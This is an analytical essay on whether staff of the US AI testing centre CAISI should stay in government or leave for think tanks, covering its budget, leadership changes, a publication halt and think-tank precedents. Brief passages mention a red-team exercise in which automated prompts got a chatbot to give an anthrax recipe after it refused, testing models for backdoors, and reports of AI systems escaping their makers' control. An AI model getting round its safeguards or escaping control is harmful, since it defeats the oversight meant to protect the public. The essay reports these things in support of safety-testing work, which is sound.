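# Keeping government AI safety expertise alive through a hostile administration: staying in post or building capacity outside

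## The US government's AI testing centre and the choice its staff face

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests artificial intelligence systems for the US government, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. CAISI's staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, and concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Since January 2025 they have worked under an administration that came to power opposed to much of what the office stood for. They can stay or take their skills to a think tank, an AI company, an independent testing organisation or a state government.

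The choice affects both the staff's careers and any later president who wants working AI testing. That president will have to start from whatever people, agreements and equipment remain in government or within reach of it. Staying and leaving both have serious defenders, who disagree about which would let the president start sooner.

### What CAISI does

The office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most writing about it uses the name CAISI.

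The centre's job is to be the AI industry's main federal contact for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities relevant to cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download, NIST reported.

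NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The frontier assessment team works with AI companies to test models before release. Staff must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

The work of the centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute in London, is easier to observe. For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four experts there try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the model refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced the recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company that made the model, which tries to fix the weakness. Much of an evaluator's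 time is spent on less dramatic work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has costed CAISI's work in detail, describes evaluators trying different software set-ups around a model to bring out its full ability, then reading hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether a failure came from the model or from a badly made question.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration launched the institute in 2023 as an offshoot of a broad executive order on AI, and announced it at Britain's AI safety summit that November. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, recalls worries at the time ranging from biased algorithms to threats to civilisation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not.

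The institute had little money even under a friendly president. FedScoop reported that Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute in the same year it cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%. A Democrat and a Republican in the House had requested another $10 million for the institute, but Congress did not grant it. In July 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology, awarded the institute a one-off $10 million (GSA 2024).

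President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open without the policy that had created it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, after NIST's own director had already left. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that the new administration's intentions were not publicly known. The institute's staff did not travel to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation.

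On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half of the staff who handled federal subsidies and research money for computer chips under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The plan targeted probationary employees, federal workers in the first year or two of a job, who have weaker protection against dismissal. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new, as Meyer pointed out. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious, reporting that officials had not yet decided the scope of the cuts and that the institute's staff "could" face them.

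On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number reported earlier. Axios (2025) placed 42 of them in the chips offices and added that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two totals. Neither outlet placed any of the other 31 in the AI Safety Institute. On these figures, the institute lost no researchers or engineers in the March dismissals. It lost at most 31 support staff and may well have lost none.

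Resignations are harder to count. Kelly resigned, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions further departures without giving a number. Still, the core of the technical team stayed. In July 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer that it was testing frontier models much as it had under Biden. An official who resigned in February 2025 because they expected the institute to disappear would have been wrong, though the expectation was not foolish given the reporting available then.

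Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the office's first change of name in June 2025. Slides from NIST (2025) show the office staying within NIST and taking on the role of industry's point of contact. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the mandate moved towards national security and foreign competitors. A month later the administration, which had nearly dismissed many of the office's staff in the winter, gave it seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan, its main statement of AI policy.

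CAISI did not get a lasting director. When NIST presented its AI work in March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the centre (NIST, 2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from the first Trump administration (MeriTalk), resigned after three months. In Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation, a Commerce official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November 2026. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, was running CAISI as acting director alongside the rest of the agency.

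The office's chain of command has also become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISI still reports to NIST's director. Some critics expect political pressure on its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it attention and money.

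### Budget and staff beside the British institute

CAISI looks weakest on funding, which is usually compared with Britain's. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British AI Security Institute reports £66 million per financial year. Transformer put the British figure at almost six times CAISI's, ABC News at about eight times, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* at roughly ten times.

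Most of the spread comes from how each source counts the American side. The Institute for Progress arrives at $15 million for 2026 by adding to the $10 million appropriation half of the Technology Modernization Fund award, which it treats as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, £66 million is about $88 million:

- $88 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9, the "almost six times" figure;
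- $88 million ÷ $10 million = 8.8, which different rounding and exchange rates can turn into eight or ten.

The higher ratio is now the better guide because the second year of the loan ended with federal fiscal year 2026 on 30 September, and in November ABC News still gave the office's allocation as $10 million a year. The New York Times' comparison is easy to misread, since it sets £360 million of backing for the British institute beside about $10 million for CAISI "this year". The £360 million is more than five times the institute's annual budget and looks like a multi-year total.

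CAISI's staff numbers are less clear. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has around thirty. CAISI's budget is consistent with that estimate. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them, with nothing left for computing. Thirty people in six teams is about five per team, so two or three resignations can leave the government without anyone who tests for a particular danger.

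Several people in power want the office to grow. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requests $27 million for it. A bipartisan House bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year, though its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. At a hearing in July 2026, Kratsios agreed that more resources would help and said that recruitment was hard because good evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector.

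### What a person can carry out of the door

A larger budget would buy only some of what an evaluation needs. Evaluation capacity has six parts, and a resignation affects them in very different ways.

| Part | What it consists of at CAISI | What a departing official takes |
|---|---|---|
| People | Engineers, security specialists, biologists and measurement scientists | Their own skill, without their colleagues' |
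| Security clearances | Official findings that the government may trust a person with classified information | Perhaps the finding, for a time, but no use of it without a new sponsoring employer and a need to know |
| Model access | Voluntary agreements with companies, including for tests before release | Nothing |
| Computing power | Machines and computing time for large-scale tests | Nothing |
| Authority | Instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the White House | Nothing |
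| Relationships | Formal agreements with agencies and outside groups, and personal trust | The personal trust |

Model access deserves the most attention, because neither a government post nor technical skill guarantees it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public over fears about hacking, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. Yet the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends American critical infrastructure, still lacked access weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress. Companies decide who gets access, and they have reason to favour testers whose work they respect. An official who resigns loses access immediately, while the office keeps it, though perhaps only as long as it employs people the companies take seriously.

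Staff who leave CAISI give up little authority, because it has little. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings, as Transformer observed, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. During the 2026 dispute over export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office appears to have tested one of them days before that model went offline. The decision came out of a contest among the president's advisers, and the tests seem to have had little influence on it. CAISI also does not lead all of the government's testing. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the classified measurement of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency.

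CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, belongs to the office, as does its research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. But informal contacts, such as an engineer a staff member regularly rings at a company, belong to the staff member who made them.

Someone who leaves takes one part nearly whole and only pieces of two others, which favours staying, up to a point. But what is left behind is safe only while the office is, and a junior official cannot protect it by staying. In May 2026, for example, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

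### What counts as a hostile administration

The office's chances of survival depend on the attitude of those above it. A hostile administration is one that opposes an office's mission, distrusts its staff or wants the office reduced. Any of these can occur without the others, and an official who treats them as the same will misjudge the risk. An administration that dislikes the mission may keep skilled staff but give them different work. One that wants the testing but distrusts the testers may keep the office and replace those who run it.

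All three have appeared since January 2025, at different times and in different people. Revoking Biden's order rejected the mission as Biden had framed it, and the February 2025 layoff plan would have shrunk the office regardless of what anyone thought of its work. The removal of Burns, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, looks like distrust of a person. Yet Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, weeks before the layoff plan became public. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June 2026 asking it to let CAISI continue its work, after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results.

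The larger shift came in 2026, as models grew better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump's June order set up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The administration did not publish the terms, and on 9 September a group of advocates called for their release in a letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Later that month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which also explains CAISI's newest name.

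Six frontier developers are party to the Accord. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported in early October, after he met the companies' leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the Force has no statutory authority. In November, the administration had yet to explain how it would check that companies kept their commitments.

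Reuters described CAISI as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. CAISI's outside partnerships also continue. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, in late October. DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models.

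The administration of late 2026 wants to know what AI models can do, so on this record it is hard to call it hostile to testing as such. It has been much less willing to let the testers publish, give them stable leadership or impose binding requirements on companies, and the budget has not changed. The institute went from apparent closure to seventeen new tasks in about five months. For someone deciding whether to resign, the speed of that change matters as much as its direction, because the administration's attitude could reverse just as quickly.

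### The options and the calendar

An official at CAISI can stay, keep the tests running and try to keep the team and its agreements intact. One who leaves might draft plans for a future government at a think tank, or continue hands-on work with frontier models at an AI company or independent evaluator. State governments are another option, since several legislatures have begun writing their own rules for AI developers. Officials could also divide these roles among themselves, with some staying while others leave and prepare to return.

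The next president could take office on 20 January 2029. By then, someone who left when Kelly did would have been out of government for almost four years, and someone who resigns in December 2026 would have been out for a little over two.

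## The case for staying in government

In February 2025, a federal employee with almost four years' experience in AI governance asked 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, whether to stay in government. The employee had no leadership role and had doubted the job's value even before the change of president. The employee was considering spending the next four years at a company or non-profit, transferring to the Department of Agriculture because of an interest in food systems, or staying until the administration took the job away.

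In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser said that staying in government "could be worth it" if possible. The adviser thought US policy might be the most important way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in the near future. Few federal staff understood AI and its risks well, and the political climate could leave even fewer, so someone with four years' experience had plenty to contribute without being in charge of anything. The adviser also expected the government to settle down somewhat after two chaotic months.

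The adviser qualified this advice, warning that job insecurity could wear the employee down and that nobody should make themselves miserable in a job they could not sustain. The adviser also suggested finding others in the same position for support. In case the employee did need to leave, the adviser pointed to openings at the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and the Secure AI Project, though other departing officials might be competing for them. The adviser was less keen on a move to the Department of Agriculture, because the employee would be leaving a field they had experience in for a job that might be no more stable. Most of all, the adviser wanted the employee to keep working on AI policy.

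All this is one person's judgement, not based on data about officials who stayed or left. But much of it consists of predictions that can be checked against CAISI's record since then.

### Why it helps to be inside already

A longer guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, gives more of the reasoning. Career civil servants keep their posts when the presidency changes hands, while political appointees usually leave. Chances to change policy often come suddenly, after a crisis or a discovery, and people who only start learning the subject then may be too late to have much influence. Federal hiring can take months, and a security clearance can take more than a year. An evaluator already at CAISI when a crisis comes can start work on it that day, while an equally good one outside may still be waiting to start when it ends.

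The guide's main example supports only part of this argument. During COVID-19, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers almost overnight. That is a good reason to learn a subject early, but people can do that at a university or think tank. The argument favours staying only if government offers something experts cannot get elsewhere.

One possible reason to stay is to preserve the government's view of the most powerful AI models. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official who had worked closely with the AI Safety Institute said that the administration's aversion to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that the danger would come later, as the government lost sight of these models. The official also thought this would hurt the administration itself, because it wanted the United States to dominate AI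 and Lutnick wanted a say in how. If that is right, even leaders who dislike an office's mission have reasons to keep its experts, although they may not recognize those reasons until something alarms them.

The shortage has worsened, as the adviser feared, at least in parts of the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, written around the time of the 2026 G7 summit, reported that David Sacks, one of the two main architects of Trump's AI policy, had stepped back and that the other, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. The national cyber director's head of policy was also leaving, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. Each departure makes the remaining experts more necessary, though that does not mean anyone will listen to them.

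### What CAISI's staff kept

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This is a running total, so it may include work from the last months of the Biden administration. The office announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. If the count starts then, the office of around thirty people completed about two evaluations a month.

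The agreements also survived. CAISI renegotiated the two from 2024 to fit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An office that had looked doomed in February 2025 now had agreements with five leading developers. xAI's agreement is striking because Musk's company had not signed up to help the institute under Biden, though several of its rivals had.

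These agreements give CAISI's staff access that few people outside government could arrange. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model is capable of when it refuses dangerous requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

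It is harder to say how much of this access the staff saved by staying, because the companies had their own reasons to sign in May 2026, when the White House was turning towards testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI had been expected to move from AI safety to speeding AI up, yet had gone on evaluating models. The best evidence for staying is that when the White House changed its mind, the government already had a team that had done dozens of evaluations and included Paul Christiano and others from the Biden period. It could expand the work immediately. If the team had resigned in early 2025, the government would first have had to recruit a new one.

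### Executive Order 14409

Trump made testing federal policy again on 2 June 2026, with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of securing frontier models. It gave them 60 days to complete two tasks.

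The three agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached that level, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

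CAISI does not appear in the order. Its closest link to the process is the requirement that the three lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked just over sixteen months before issuing his own. The administration had come to want a capacity it once scorned, as the case for staying predicts, but it put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive part. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

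CAISI's staff may still be needed. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do technical work such as building the tests. CISA had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The classified process also covers only cyber abilities, so the order leaves CAISI's work on chemical and biological dangers unchanged. Transformer mentions reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was drawing up.

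Secrecy around the framework gives officials another reason to stay. The White House declared it final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A think-tank researcher who wants to improve the government's testing rules therefore cannot read them, while an official at CAISI,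 which has a part in the framework, might be able to.

### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

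The pause that the Journal described has been long. In early November, the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). There was at least one exception in July, when NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by CAISI and the British institute. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, which came out of a partnership with CAISI, followed in October. CAISI had an outside partner in both cases, which may have made publication easier, though two cases are too few to show a pattern.

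The public may have lost less information about American models than the word "halt" implies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency about testing, so even before June the public had no guarantee of seeing the results. The loss of CAISI's public reports on Chinese models is clearer. CAISI published critical evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, which businesses could use when deciding whether to build on a free Chinese model.

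### Support from both parties

Those reports had won CAISI support in Congress. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre carry on, basing much of his request on them. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and with exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. He also argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests. Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked that the NSA and CAISI work together, and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

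On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking why the administration had removed two of CAISI's leaders, taken down documents about its testing agreements and blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also invoked Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". He cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left that subject out, and asked whether future evaluations would cover it. He set a deadline of 1 September for answers.

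Publication had not resumed by November, despite the two letters. But a Republican and a Democrat had both defended an office that seemed to have no supporters early in 2025. Both cited work that its staff had done under Trump, which officials who resigned in 2025 could not have provided.

The House bill to write the centre into law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would go further than a letter. Transformer argues that this would partly insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The added stability might also help it recruit. Congress can protect a working office more easily than it can recreate one, which is another reason for the centre's staff to stay and keep it going.

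### Little say in the decisions

The staff kept their access to models but had little say over what the government did about them. In the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Lutnick signed the letter imposing export controls, and Anthropic took both models down. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen communication with the company. Axios reported that while Lutnick discussed wider access to the models at the G7 summit, CAISI's director was holding technical meetings in Washington.

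Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved, both in that episode and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have told the companies things in private that they did not publish, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But if its staff did find serious flaws, the public record does not show it, and a future president who wants proof of the team's competence will have to look inside the government.

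Working in government, then, does not guarantee influence over its decisions. 80,000 Hours' guide distinguishes formal powers, such as control of export licences, from the informal influence of a trusted adviser. CAISI has almost no formal powers, so its staff depend on informal influence, and in the summer of 2026 the people the president listened to were mostly getting their advice elsewhere.

### Closer to the White House

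In October the administration moved to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said, in an account relayed by Reuters, that the plan was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The official wanted the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. The change could address the complaint that nobody consults the testers.

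It could also end their independence. Cairncross had helped order staff to stop publishing, and would now supervise some of them. ABC News reported that critics fear officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the AI industry. The two former officials who described the new reporting lines spoke only anonymously, to avoid repercussions for current staff. No account so far shows anyone changing a result, but outsiders would have little way to notice while the reports remain unpublished.

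The move matters to a future president mainly because of the people involved. Three senior officials would be about a tenth of a staff of thirty. If they become associated with this White House, the next president may not want them, even if they remain career civil servants.

### Whether a silenced office is worth keeping

The main objection to staying is that CAISI's people, though still skilled, lend credibility to decisions they did not shape. When the government blocks or clears a model, most people who know it has expert testers will assume the tests influenced the decision. In the Anthropic dispute, the tests apparently had little influence. The better known the evaluators are, the more reassuring this assumption becomes, and they cannot correct it in public. If they resigned, their reputations would at least stop making the process more credible.

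So far this is more a risk than a documented harm. Neither Transformer nor Axios describes an official citing CAISI's results to justify the action against Anthropic. The secret testing framework increases the risk because the government could announce that it had reviewed a model without disclosing the tests or results. An official who stays under those conditions will see no sign that the work is doing some good inside government and has to trust that it is.

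The reply is that the loss of published reports is among the easiest of these losses to reverse. Officials stopped the reports with an instruction, and a new president's officials could lift it with another on their first day. Evaluators who had stayed would have current methods and years of unpublished results. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that they could start quickly, since it appeared less than two months after the halt began. A president who inherited an empty office would have to hire people, wait for their clearances and win back the companies' trust before the office could publish anything.

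This reply works for publication, but it does not cover everything CAISI lost. Lifting the halt would not declassify results from secret tests or release what companies had supplied in confidence. It would also leave the lead on cyber testing with the NSA, which by January 2029 would have had more than two years to build its own methods and relationships. Not publishing also weakens the support that might protect the office in the meantime, because Budd and Khanna both based their arguments on published evaluations, which will soon be out of date.

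The reply also depends on the team still being there. Many researchers care about publishing, and evaluators can earn more at the companies whose models they test. If the halt lasted until the next inauguration, CAISI's staff would have worked under it for more than two and a half years. Some had already left by November 2026, five months into the halt.

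## The case for leaving to work at think tanks

An evaluator who leaves CAISI for a think tank can start publishing again. A few former staff with enough computing power could test downloadable Chinese models and publish much the same reports as those Senator Budd praised. But they would have no access to unreleased American models, and would have to keep quiet about what they had learned from classified tests or from companies in confidence.

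Officials who left for a think tank would also have time to plan. The Institute for Progress, for example, has estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks. A small office rarely has time for such work, and a new administration could use it in its first budget.

But the main attraction is a way back into government with more power. Blum (2025), in *Les think tanks américains sous Trump 2*, describes Washington's think tanks as a recruitment pool for the more than 4,000 posts a new president has to fill. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) lists one of their functions as giving a home to people who are out of office or expect to join a future administration. In most democracies, parties run their own institutes for this. The political scientist E.J. Fagan told Grossmann (2024), in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, that American parties have none and so depend on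 think tanks funded by a small number of wealthy donors. A think tank can act as a government-in-waiting by preparing both people and plans for its side's next administration.

An evaluator who returned to government in 2029 as an appointee could help make the decisions that CAISI's staff had little say in during 2026, and could press for a larger budget or an end to the publication halt. How likely this is depends on how often think tanks have placed people in government, and in what jobs.

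### The Heritage Foundation in 1981

The model for later attempts is *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan for the whole executive branch that the conservative Heritage Foundation prepared before the 1980 election. It filled 20 volumes, took 250 contributors and cost $100,000, according to *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation* (White, 1981). It reached Ronald Reagan's desk at the end of his first week in office. Fourteen Heritage staff served on his transition teams, and a Heritage vice president took a temporary job in the White House personnel office to help find candidates. Heritage also supplied the CVs of many possible appointees, including several of the book's authors.

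White was writing at the time, so these figures are more reliable than later accounts, though much of the article relies on interviews with Heritage's own leaders. The fourteen helped with the handover, and some may never have held a permanent post. Fagan says Reagan hired many of the chapter authors to run the departments they had written about, but gives no number.

Heritage did not get everything it wanted. *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (White, 1981) reported that by December 1981 Heritage was complaining, in a draft review of Reagan's first year, that the administration "should and could have accomplished more". The education chapter's lead author had set out to explain how to abolish the Education Department, but the department still existed in 2025, when appointees from another think tank were working to abolish it.

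The arrangement had a precedent. According to Edwards (2001) in *Think Tanks and Presidents*, John F. Kennedy's transition team borrowed offices from the Brookings Institution and worked closely with about 100 scholars.

### Democratic think tanks in 2009 and 2021

John Podesta, formerly Bill Clinton's chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003 as a progressive answer to Heritage. Its influence on Barack Obama's administration is easier to trace through a law than through the number of its staff who joined. Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate Democrats until he lost his seat, spent much of the next four years at the center working on health care. According to Fagan, Daschle's book on the subject essentially laid out what became the Affordable Care Act. Obama chose Daschle to run the health department, but the nomination failed and the plan went ahead without him.

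The bill nearly died in early 2010, when the Democrats lost their 60-seat majority in the Senate. Analysts at another progressive think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, wrote a 13-step memo on how to finish passing it using a budget procedure, and the White House followed it. Some of them had recently left the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, Congress's two main sources of neutral expertise. These former staff are perhaps the closest parallel to a CAISI evaluator who resigns, because they took their technical knowledge outside government and used it when it was needed. However, they could write a memo on Senate procedure without the security clearance, large computers or company permission that an AI evaluator may need.

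Both founders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works mainly on defence, also joined the Obama administration in 2009. *Next Round of DoD Leaders?* (2009), a trade article published that February, called CNAS the "Obama administration in waiting". The same month, CNAS (2009) announced that Michèle Flournoy had become under secretary of defense for policy. Kurt Campbell became an assistant secretary of state in June, according to CNAS's *Kurt Campbell Sworn in as Assistant Secretary of State* (2009).

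Longer lists had circulated before the inauguration. SourceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* quotes a November 2008 Wall Street Journal article that named five people with CNAS ties who were helping to run the transition or were candidates for senior jobs. Four of the five were members of its boards. One of these, Richard Danzig, was a favourite for defense secretary, but Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's appointee.

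Twelve years later, CNAS (2021) named nine experts and alumni who were joining Joe Biden's administration, along with two board members, Campbell and Avril Haines. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, repeats the total of eleven. It also lists Haines among those with ties to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so adding up the think tanks' lists would count some officials twice. Eleven is not many, given that Biden made 1,113 appointments that needed no Senate vote in his first three months alone, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

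Counts that include looser connections are much higher. Bastiaan van Apeldoorn and Naná de Graaff examined 30 officials who shaped Obama's foreign policy strategy and found that 25 had held leading positions in policy-planning groups such as the Council on Foreign Relations, according to AALEP's *GRAND STRATEGY MAKERS (GSMs) IN THE U.S. PRESIDENCY*. That count measures which circles the officials moved in, and is little evidence of where they were working when Obama hired them.

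Such connections can quickly lose their value. *The transnationalist US foreign-policy elite in exile?* (2019) applied the same method, network analysis, to Donald Trump's first administration and found it disconnected from the planning groups that had been central under Clinton, Bush and Obama. A Republican expert who had spent eight years in those groups waiting for a Republican president may well have been left without a government job in 2017.

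### Georgetown's centre in the Biden White House

The closest precedent in AI policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. At least three of its people joined the Biden White House. CSET reported that its founding director, Jason Matheny, took three technology and national security roles at once: one in the White House science office, one at the National Security Council and one as a deputy assistant to the president. CSET also reported that Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became the council's senior director for technology. Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House too.

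Three is a small number, but these people had influence. Buchanan helped write the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of that policy.

The hiring drew criticism because of who paid for CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Matheny had hired Buchanan under a law that allows temporary assignments from universities and non-profits, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary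 and the government reimbursed it.

In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about such arrangements. He argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were in effect steering the administration from the inside.

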